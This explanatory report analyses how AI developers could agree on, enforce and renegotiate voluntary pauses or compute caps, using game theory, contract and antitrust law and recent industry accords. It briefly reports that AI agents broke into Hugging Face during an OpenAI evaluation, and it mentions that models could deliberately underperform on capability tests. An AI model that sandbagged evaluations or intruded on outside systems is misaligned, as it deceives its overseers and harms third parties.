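# Renegotiating voluntary commitments among AI developers when capabilities are private knowledge

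## What developers promise one another and what each keeps private

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for customers, staff and investors, and the leaders of several have said that the whole field should slow down. A voluntary commitment among these companies is a promise of restraint, such as delaying a training run or keeping a finished model off the market. *Renegotiation* means changing the terms of an agreement already in force, with the consent of its parties. Businesses often do this with leases and supply contracts. AI developers would find it harder because courts will not enforce a mere promise and each developer knows much more about its own models than its rivals do. A company that asks for looser terms may be responding to a real change in circumstances, or it may be exploiting its rivals' ignorance of its models.

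Commitments differ in what happens to a party that breaks them. A *pledge* is a stated promise that no court or regulator can enforce as a promise. An *enforceable contract* is an agreement whose breach a court or arbitrator will remedy, usually with damages. A *self-enforcing agreement* is one that each party keeps without a court's involvement because it would lose more later by breaking it than it would gain now.

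### Pauses and compute caps

A *pause* is an agreed halt to a stated activity, and its effect depends heavily on which activity stops. A developer first pretrains a model on a large body of data, which is slow and expensive, then trains it further, tests it, and deploys it to customers. A pause on deployment leaves the developer free to train the next model and to use the new one in-house. Elon Musk, who runs the developer SpaceXAI, drew this distinction when he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A pause on pretraining applies at an earlier stage but still allows other research. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, continued smaller-scale research while it delayed its next pretraining run, and expects that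 research to make up some of the lost time, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

A *compute cap* is an agreed upper limit on the computing power used to train or run models. It restricts only this input, so a developer may still release whatever it builds under the limit and look for ways to get more out of each chip. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, an unchanged cap permits models that would previously have required twice the cap.

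A developer gains when its rivals slow down, whether or not it slows down itself, and loses ground when it delays. The gaps between companies are small enough for even a short delay to matter. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Slowing down without stopping is also a disadvantage, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded about safety reviews and monitoring in remarks that The Free Press Journal reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. So each developer would do best under an agreement that binds its rivals but not itself. Even a company that sincerely thinks it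 is the most careful in the field has the same reason to want the others to stop first.

A promise that suits every developer when they make it will still go out of date. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that point the projects that never slowed down pull ahead (quoted in Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). On that reasoning, a nine-month pause makes sense with a twelve-month lead but not with a six-month one, and the lead may shrink during the pause. A domestic *entrant* can also make the promise out of date. An entrant is a developer outside the agreement that comes close enough to the signatories to change how much the agreement benefits them. Terms may also need to loosen as confidence in safety measures grows. Altman wants limits on how far AI may surpass people that rise with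 that confidence, as NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### What outsiders cannot see

Economists distinguish between *private information*, which one party to a deal knows and the others cannot observe, and *hidden action*, which one party takes without the others being able to see it. Among AI developers, private information is mostly how capable a developer's unreleased models are, and a secret training run is an example of hidden action.

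A developer can keep private both how capable its model is and what it is training, and these secrets call for different remedies. A fair test could in principle establish the model's current capability in an afternoon, provided the developer hands over its best model and the model doesn't deliberately underperform. One inspection can't settle what a developer is training, because its conduct can change: a developer whose machines were idle on Monday may start a run on Tuesday. Hidden action also tends to create private information, since after a secret run ends, only the developer knows how strong the resulting model is.

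Most of what a rival would like to know falls under four headings.

- **Unreleased models.** The best model on sale may be well behind the best model in the building. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during one of OpenAI's internal evaluations. OpenAI's account of the breach, which The Decoder summarised in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, mentions a pre-release model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test.
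- **Algorithmic efficiency.** This is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given quantity of computing power. Two companies with identical data centres can be a long way apart, and a rival that counts chips will miss it.
- **Compute allocation.** An outsider can estimate the size of a data centre from its power supply. How its owner divides the machines between serving customers, small experiments and one large training run is much harder to tell from outside. Developers have guarded this for years: in 2023 OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, and gave competition as one of its reasons, as Harrison Dupré noted in *OpenAI CEO Warns That Competitors Will Make AI That's More Evil*.
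- **Internal use of AI in research.** Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That figure is the company's own. A rival can't recompute it, and lines of code are in any case a loose guide to how much faster the research goes.

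The last item makes a pause on deployment difficult to draft. A developer that keeps a strong model off the market but uses it to help develop its successor is complying with the pause and may be progressing faster than before.

Anthropic's pretraining delay shows that hidden action remains a problem even when a company volunteers information. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when the run begins. It also notes that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and concludes that there probably was some delay. A rival deciding whether to match the delay would want stronger evidence. OpenAI describes a similar problem. According to NDTV Profit, the company says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether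 other developers follow comparable standards.

### Two developers, A and B

Two developers, A and B, each choose to pause or race in every period, which might last a few months. The table shows their payoffs for one period, with A's listed first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs combine everything a developer cares about, including profit, market position and the risk of a disaster that would hurt both developers. The numbers are illustrative and aren't measured from any company. Their order matters first. A developer does best when it races alone, second best when both pause, third best when both race, and worst when it pauses alone.

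Suppose A and B interact only once, and each chooses whether to race or pause. If B pauses, A gets 6 by racing and 4 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 each they would get by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A pledge alone doesn't change it, because a developer that races while the other pauses still gets 6 instead of 4.

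The outcome can change if A and B play the same game repeatedly, with no known last period, and each follows a simple rule: pause as long as the other has paused, and race forever after the first breach. How well this works depends on *patience*, written δ (delta), which is how much a payoff one period from now is worth today, on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer with δ = 0.6 values a payoff of 10 next period as much as 6 now. A low δ may reflect an impatient board, or a fair chance that there will be no next period because someone will have won the race outright by then.

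If A keeps the pause, it gets 4 in every period:

4 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4/(1−δ)

If A breaks it, it gets 6 once and then 2 in every later period, because B races from then on:

6 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 6 + 2δ/(1−δ)

The pause holds when keeping it is worth at least as much as breaking it:

4/(1−δ) ≥ 6 + 2δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) gives 4 ≥ 6 − 4δ, and so δ ≥ 0.5.

With δ fixed at 0.6, keeping the pause is worth 4/0.4 = 10 to each developer and breaking it is worth 6 + 1.2/0.4 = 9, so the pause is self-enforcing by a margin of 1. B's threat is also believable, because once A is racing, B gets 2 by racing and 0 by staying paused. Mutual racing is the *fallback* in this example, which is what a party gets if the agreement lapses or no new one replaces it.

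A margin of 1 is small. Suppose a breakthrough at A raises its payoff from racing alone from 6 to 8. Breaking the pause is now worth 8 + 3 = 11 to A, and keeping it is worth 10, so the old terms no longer give A enough reason to keep it. B cannot see this change, which is A's private information. If A asks for better terms, B has to guess whether the breakthrough is real, because A would make the same request without one. Hidden action can also weaken the threat of punishment that sustains the pause. The calculation assumes that B learns at the end of each period what A did in it. If A can race in secret, B will punish it late or never.

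A patience of 0.6 makes the pause possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing in every period is just as stable. If A expects B to race in every period, A's best reply is to do the same, and likewise for B. Whether they pause or race depends on what each expects of the other.

### The developers' own account

Employees of the frontier companies have described their situation in much the same terms. In July 2026, 1,171 of them, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They write that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They say industry and government may need the option of gaining more time, but each company and country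 is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but they do not ask for a pause.

The personal comments beneath the statement are blunter. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a prisoner's dilemma when he writes that going slower would help but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination. In game theory, common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. It would be useful to A and B in the example because whether they pause or race depends on their expectations. Schulman would also like the companies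 to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

The statement is good evidence that people in senior posts see a coordination problem. It is weaker evidence that their companies would accept any particular limit, because signing carried little risk and no obligations, so even a company that meant to race could let its staff sign. Anthropic has been more specific about its own conditions. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes the company as saying that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. *Verification* here means checking a party's claims or conduct with evidence that the party does not control.

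### Whether to slow down at all

Many people think a slowdown would do harm. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, has argued that it lets adversaries with no such scruples catch up, and Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. President Trump has refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If they are right, the table's 4 for pausing together is too high. A third developer could overtake A and B while both wait, so pausing together may be worth less to them than racing together, and then they have no cooperation worth protecting. Someone who thinks the dangers are exaggerated would instead raise the 2 for racing together, with the same result.

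Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects on behalf of people who don't appear in the table. He says in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that a few powerful companies in one country would be agreeing among themselves how fast the technology may advance, and he doesn't want them doing it under a waiver from competition law. His objection is strong because two firms that jointly hold back a product look a lot like a cartel from the outside, and the payoff of 4 each for A and B doesn't measure the effects on their customers or smaller competitors.

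Some supporters of pacing also have doubts about it. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed the July statement while thinking that deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and might do more harm than good; he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first and because the benefits are large. He asks for a slower pace instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants to go further. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China could cover, so he wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a hard push for an international deal. Their disagreement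 is partly about how long the safety work will take, which nobody knows.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there was no public record of AI developers agreeing to a mutual pause or compute cap. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace on the same Saturday in September, according to Berkowitz. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month, and Anthropic later delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks, but each company acted alone. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have been working together on safety, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, but this is not an agreement to pause. On 30 November OpenAI proposed common capability limits, to be measured partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It did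 not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen after a breach, as Diario TI observed in *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The milestones that six companies discussed with the White House on 3 December, under a voluntary accord, cover internal controls, board review and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

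## Choosing between a pledge, a contract and a law

Developers that want to pause together can publish a pledge, sign an enforceable contract, or ask for a law that applies to all developers. The legal form determines who can reopen the terms later and what consequences a developer faces for breaking them. It also matters because rivals that agree to hold back a product risk violating American antitrust law.

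### What a court needs before it enforces a promise

In American law a promise has to meet several conditions to become an enforceable contract. The parties have to agree, usually by one making an offer that the other accepts. Each has to give something in return for the other's promise, which lawyers call *consideration*. If two developers promise each other to pause, each promise is consideration for the other. A company that simply announces a pause has received nothing for it and can usually drop it. The terms also have to be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them. A promise to "develop AI responsibly" is too vague, while a promise to start no training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations before 1 June is clear enough. Finally, there has to be a remedy that the court can order to make up for the breach.

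The usual remedy for breach of contract is money damages, set to leave the injured party as well off as if the other had kept its word. In the payoff table for A and B, B gets 4 when both pause and 0 when A races alone, so B's loss is 4. If A must pay 4 in damages, it keeps only 6 − 4 = 2 from racing, which is less than the 4 it gets from pausing. A then has a reason to keep the pause even if it will never deal with B again. But this assumes that B always wins in court. If B can prove a breach only one time in four, A expects to pay 1 and keep 5, which is more than the 4 it gets from pausing.

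B would also struggle to prove the size of its loss, because it would have to show how its business would have done if A had waited. The parties can avoid this problem by setting the sum in the contract. American courts enforce an agreed sum that is a reasonable forecast of the loss, but not one large enough to look like a punishment. A judge can also order A to stop the forbidden run. This suits a race better than money does, because a payment won't restore B's place. But B has to get the order before the run ends. An arbitrator chosen in advance might act faster and keep the evidence out of the public record.

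### Facts that both developers know and neither can prove

A court can act only on facts that someone proves to it. Oliver Hart, John Moore and other economists who study *incomplete contracts* (contracts that leave some future events unaddressed) therefore separate *observable* facts, which both parties can see, from *verifiable* facts, which a party can prove to a court. A restaurant owner and her chef may both know that the cooking has got worse, but neither could easily prove it to a judge, so a bonus for good cooking would be hard to enforce.

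A developer can often observe a rival model's capability without being able to verify it in court. Suppose a contract allows developer B to resume training once developer A's best model is "substantially more capable" than B's. B's engineers may be certain from using A's products that A has passed that threshold. In court, A's experts would pick tests on which the two models score alike, B's would pick tests that show a gap, and each side would accuse the other of running the tests badly. Enforcement is even harder if A hasn't released the model, because B can't observe its capability at all.

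OpenAI's charter commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter's example of a *trigger*, an event that opens the terms to change, is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, objects that OpenAI has given no measurable criteria for any part of this commitment. A judge would have no way to decide whether the company should have started assisting.

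Drafters can base a contract's terms on something that leaves a record, such as a date, a meter reading from a data centre, or a score on a named test run by a named tester, instead of on capability. These are easier to prove but further from what the parties care about. A compute cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve, and a developer that wants to stay under a score limit can train its model to do badly on that test. The terms a court can enforce are therefore often the ones that need renegotiating soonest. Courts rarely revise terms themselves and, as in treaty law, excuse a party because of changed circumstances only in narrow cases, so the parties have to write their own renegotiation procedure into the contract.

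### What a broken pledge costs

B can't sue A over a broken pledge, but employees, customers and investors may still penalize A. Researchers who joined a company because of its promises can leave. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead also quotes a second safety researcher, who left OpenAI a few months later and warned that rivals who cut corners push everyone to speed up. Such departures hurt a company because specialists are scarce, but these two did not stop OpenAI from releasing models, and neither researcher was protesting about a promise to a rival. Damage to a company's reputation is also uncertain, because customers and politicians can punish only a breach they hear about, and a training run may stay secret for months.

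Lying about a pledge is riskier than breaking it. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bars deceptive business conduct. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* reports that in July 2026 the FTC, which enforces the Act, proposed a policy on the stated and implied promises AI companies make about their products. The proposal deals with chatbots that give politically slanted answers while their makers promise neutrality, and some critics doubt that the agency's powers are as broad as the proposal's wording. But the same rule could apply to a company that uses a safety pledge to help sell a chatbot and secretly ignores the pledge.

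Investors may have a stronger claim, because American securities law penalises materially false statements to them. That law covers Anthropic's prospectus, and OpenAI also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*.

These rules punish deception, and a developer that made a promise sincerely and later drops it openly has usually deceived nobody. That helps parties who expect to renegotiate, because changing the terms openly carries little legal risk, while a secret breach may carry a lot. A drafter can build on this by having each developer publish a signed statement every quarter that it has started no training run above the agreed limit since its previous statement. A court can test such a statement much more easily than a promise about future conduct. B would still get nothing, because any fine would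 go to the government and any damages to the investors.

### Why a joint pause can look like a cartel

Holland & Knight, an American law firm, treats antitrust as the central legal problem for any agreement to slow AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal *per se*, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement, the court doesn't consider the reasons for it. For most others, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

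A bare agreement between rivals to produce less falls under antitrust law's per se ban, and a joint pause can easily look like one. If A and B agree to keep finished models off the market, customers have fewer products to choose from, whatever the motive. Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court puts in this category.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an association couldn't overrule it by arguing that competition was harmful in its own field. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collects the views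 of antitrust experts, one contributor cites this case against letting agencies trade competition for safety.

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026 over the calls for a slowdown. They seek to represent a nationwide class, and claim that the companies agreed on 12 September to slow down, the same day their leaders all endorsed a slower pace. They also say that slower development would make their subscriptions worth less, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that they trace the alleged coordination to the staff statement of July.

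The subscribers don't need a signed contract to bring such a case, since section 1 also covers informal understandings. A and B therefore gain no immunity by calling their deal a pledge. But the subscribers must prove there was an agreement, and public remarks by executives who share a view may not be enough.

The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research from antitrust liability. Courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover their actual losses rather than the triple damages that antitrust law normally allows. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, however, so A and B could use it to develop a common safety test but not to agree to hold back any model that fails.

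### Why stronger terms carry more legal risk

A written limit, a fixed period and a penalty for breach would help B prove that A had broken a pause agreement, but they would also help a customer prove that A and B had agreed to restrict output. Courts generally refuse to enforce an agreement that violates antitrust law. A and B could therefore negotiate a damages clause, be unable to enforce it when one of them breaks the pause, and then owe their customers triple damages. If they keep the terms vague to protect themselves, neither can be sure what the other has promised.

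Reopening the deal adds to the risk because the parties have to exchange information. When A's breakthrough raises its payoff from racing alone from 6 to 8, B will want evidence before it grants A better terms, most obviously test results from the unreleased model, the training plan and the intended release date. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* places discussions of model capabilities, release timing and training investment close to the line between lawful cooperation and restraint of competition. Regulators have good reason to worry about these discussions. If B learns that A won't release anything for six months, B can delay its own product or raise its prices without any further agreement.

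A common precaution is to give the sensitive material to an outsider who tells the rivals only what they need to know, perhaps just whether A's model passed an agreed threshold. Mondaq also advises companies to keep making decisions independently. They can easily do so while sharing reports of attacks, but in a mutual pause each developer gives up some of its independence in return for the other's promise.

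### The argument that safety cooperation is already lawful

Several current and former antitrust officials think AI companies need no special treatment. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, so no exemption is needed. Mondaq, which reports both remarks, also points to a 2014 statement by the federal antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise concerns.

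OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said in September that he saw no need for a waiver to cover the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Felstead concedes that most safety collaborations might survive a legal challenge, but he thinks the uncertainty alone is enough to deter companies.

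Most of this reassurance is about sharing warnings and test methods, which is much easier to defend than agreeing on speed. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic, he argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the *ancillary restraints* doctrine protects them. Under that doctrine, a court may allow a restriction that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. For example, A and B might run a joint testing programme and agree not to deploy any model until the programme has finished testing it.

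John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the companies have made their position harder to defend by presenting the slowdown as their aim. He told Clubic that they could have stressed shared safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence. Holland & Knight similarly expects a court to view joint investment in safety research more favorably if each company sets its own timetable. But Bergmayer also says that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, however it is worded.

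Competitors can have little legal room to cooperate. According to Clubic, European carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars for that agreement. A compute cap also sets a ceiling, often with no joint project to justify it, so Lawrence's argument fits a pause for testing better than it fits a cap.

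### Asking the government for guidance, a waiver or a law

Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a specific plan before they carry it out. The department answers in a *business review letter*. Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed a formal exemption, and many of them wanted this kind of guidance.

The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). New guidelines would show companies only how the agencies intend to act. Courts may find them persuasive, but private plaintiffs can sue regardless, as Mondaq points out. A letter covers only the plan that the companies described, so A and B might need a new one each time they change the terms.

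Amodei wants the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News. Mediation could help the companies reach terms, but it wouldn't make the terms legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not obtained it in the way Congress prescribed.

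A new exemption therefore has to come from Congress. Felstead proposes amending the research Act to permit output restrictions that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, through an open, reviewable and time-limited process. The time limit would suit a pause that the parties expect to renegotiate, since they would have to justify the terms again at each renewal. By October 2026 AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broader exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

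According to The Indian Express, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers that would protect them from challengers. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes similar doubts among lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

Congress could also impose a pause or a cap directly. Developers that only obey a statute have made no agreement with one another for a plaintiff to challenge. The subscribers suing the four companies say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A law could also cover entrants that never signed anything, and it could let a regulator demand evidence that rivals would hesitate to show each other.

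Legislation moves slowly, which is a drawback for anyone who expects to change the terms. One of the Chamber's contributors warns that new technology could make a statutory exemption obsolete, and a statutory compute cap would have the same problem. Congress could speed up changes by letting an agency set the cap, but established companies would then have a reason to lobby the agency for limits that hurt newcomers. An American law would also have little power over a foreign developer that does no business in the United States.

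### The 2023 White House commitments

Two American administrations have chosen pledges instead. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, prevent theft of unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and report publicly on what their models can do.

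The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* lists eight commitments, none of which is a pause or a compute cap. It contains no penalties and no procedure for judging compliance or changing the terms. The companies intended their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

The scope of the White House voluntary commitments changed within two months. The July version applied to models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. In September the White House reworded it to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The new wording covered the next model from a company well behind the frontier, even if the July wording would have excluded it.

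A change of president then put the commitments in doubt. For *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, FedScoop asked all 16 companies after the November 2024 election whether they would keep their promises. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

To measure what the companies had done, Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the original wording, and scored each of the 16 companies on every item, making 480 judgements. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the item described. Two of the researchers scored everything independently and agreed on 75.6% of the judgements, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Since two careful readers disagreed on about a quarter of the judgements, the wording is probably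 too loose for a contract that a court would have to interpret.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government.

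Companies scored lowest on model security, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The individual scores they describe fit the 17% figure.

A company may score low because it published little evidence of compliance, even if it kept its promises. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish such evidence, and companies have good reason to keep details of their model security private. High scores are hard to interpret too, because a company might have done the same things without the pledge. Most of the items also demand far less of a company than pausing while a rival trains, so OpenAI's 83% is weak evidence that it would keep to a pause. To make future pledges easier to judge, Wang and colleagues recommend precise wording, terms that fit each type of company,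 and a public compliance report from each company, perhaps after six months.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a pledge with fewer signatories and a narrower purpose. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). All of these companies except Musk's had also made the 2023 commitments.

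Under the accord, each company monitors its models during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord's wording varies in strength. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that companies "should" adopt the controls, but the signatories also write that they "are committed to doing this" in the passages reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

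Trump called the accord "morally binding". It sets no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, as Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains. It also does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so one company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply.

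Administration officials and the six companies added dates on 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing. CNA lists what the White House announced:

- **By 31 December 2026**, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting their internal controls into practice.
- **By 31 January 2027**, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance.

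An advantage of a pledge is that the companies could take on these more precise terms without a court or a vote in Congress. The dates make failure easier to spot than it was under the 2023 commitments, although the accord still has no penalty for missing one. The outside auditors may find evidence that Wang and colleagues could not, but the auditors will report to each company's board, so rivals and the public may never see it.

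Antitrust law threatens the accord less than it would a pause, because each company promises to control and audit its own models and none agrees to limit its output. But the signatories also promise to meet regularly to set standards, and a voluntary accord can't protect them from antitrust law if they discuss release dates at those meetings.

### Combining the forms

A drafter can split one agreement into parts that take different legal forms. Each developer could sign an ordinary service contract with an outside auditor, covering access, confidentiality and a duty to report. A court could enforce that contract without ruling on who may train which models. The pause could remain a pledge, tied to a joint testing programme to improve its chances under antitrust law, while the developers ask Congress for authority to make it binding. The table compares the basic forms under American law.

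| | Who can change the terms | Who decides on breach | What breach costs | How it binds an entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | Each developer can revise or withdraw its own promise; joint wording needs the others' consent | No official judge; rivals, staff and the public form their own views | Lost trust, departing staff and retaliation by rivals; legal liability if the developer lied to customers or investors | Only if the entrant chooses to join |
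| **Enforceable contract** | All the parties together, or whoever the contract names | A court or arbitrator, on facts that a party can prove | Damages, a reasonable agreed sum or an order to stop; possibly nothing if the contract breaks antitrust law | Only if the entrant signs |
| **Law** | The legislature, or an agency that it authorises | A regulator and the courts | The fines, orders or other penalties in the statute | Without its consent, if it falls within the law's scope and reach |

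## Company promises that can be changed when a rival moves

A company can revise its own safety promise by publishing a new version, without negotiating with anyone. Its rivals still have reason to study the conditions under which it may do so, because a promise that lapses as soon as competition gets tough gives them little reason to slow down.

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. More than a dozen developers signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, a document that describes which capabilities would be too dangerous without safeguards and what the company will do about them. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI also made a promise in its 2018 charter about what it will do if another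 project gets ahead. The table compares how these four documents deal with change.

| | What triggers the change | Who judges the trigger | What the company must publish | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seoul commitments (2024)** | Developments in the science | Each company | The change and its reasons | Whether an update appeared, but often not whether the reasons are true |
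| **OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025)** | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its own safety staff | An acknowledgement that it is adjusting its requirements | The rival's release and some of its safeguards |
| **Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 (February 2026)** | Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor | Anthropic | Regular reports on risk and a roadmap for safety work | Released models, but not the lead between unreleased ones |
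| **OpenAI's charter (2018)** | A safety-conscious project comes close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) first | OpenAI, since the charter names nobody else | Nothing specific | Very little, since the charter sets no measurable test |

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul signatories wrote that their approaches "may evolve in the future" because the science is still developing, and they promised to explain any change in public. "Approaches" refers to all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. The fourth contains the strictest promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if the company can't keep the risks below its thresholds. Read literally, the wording lets a company revise even that promise if it publishes its reasons. Only three broad outcomes stay fixed: companies are to manage severe risks effectively, be accountable for doing so, and be transparent about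 it.
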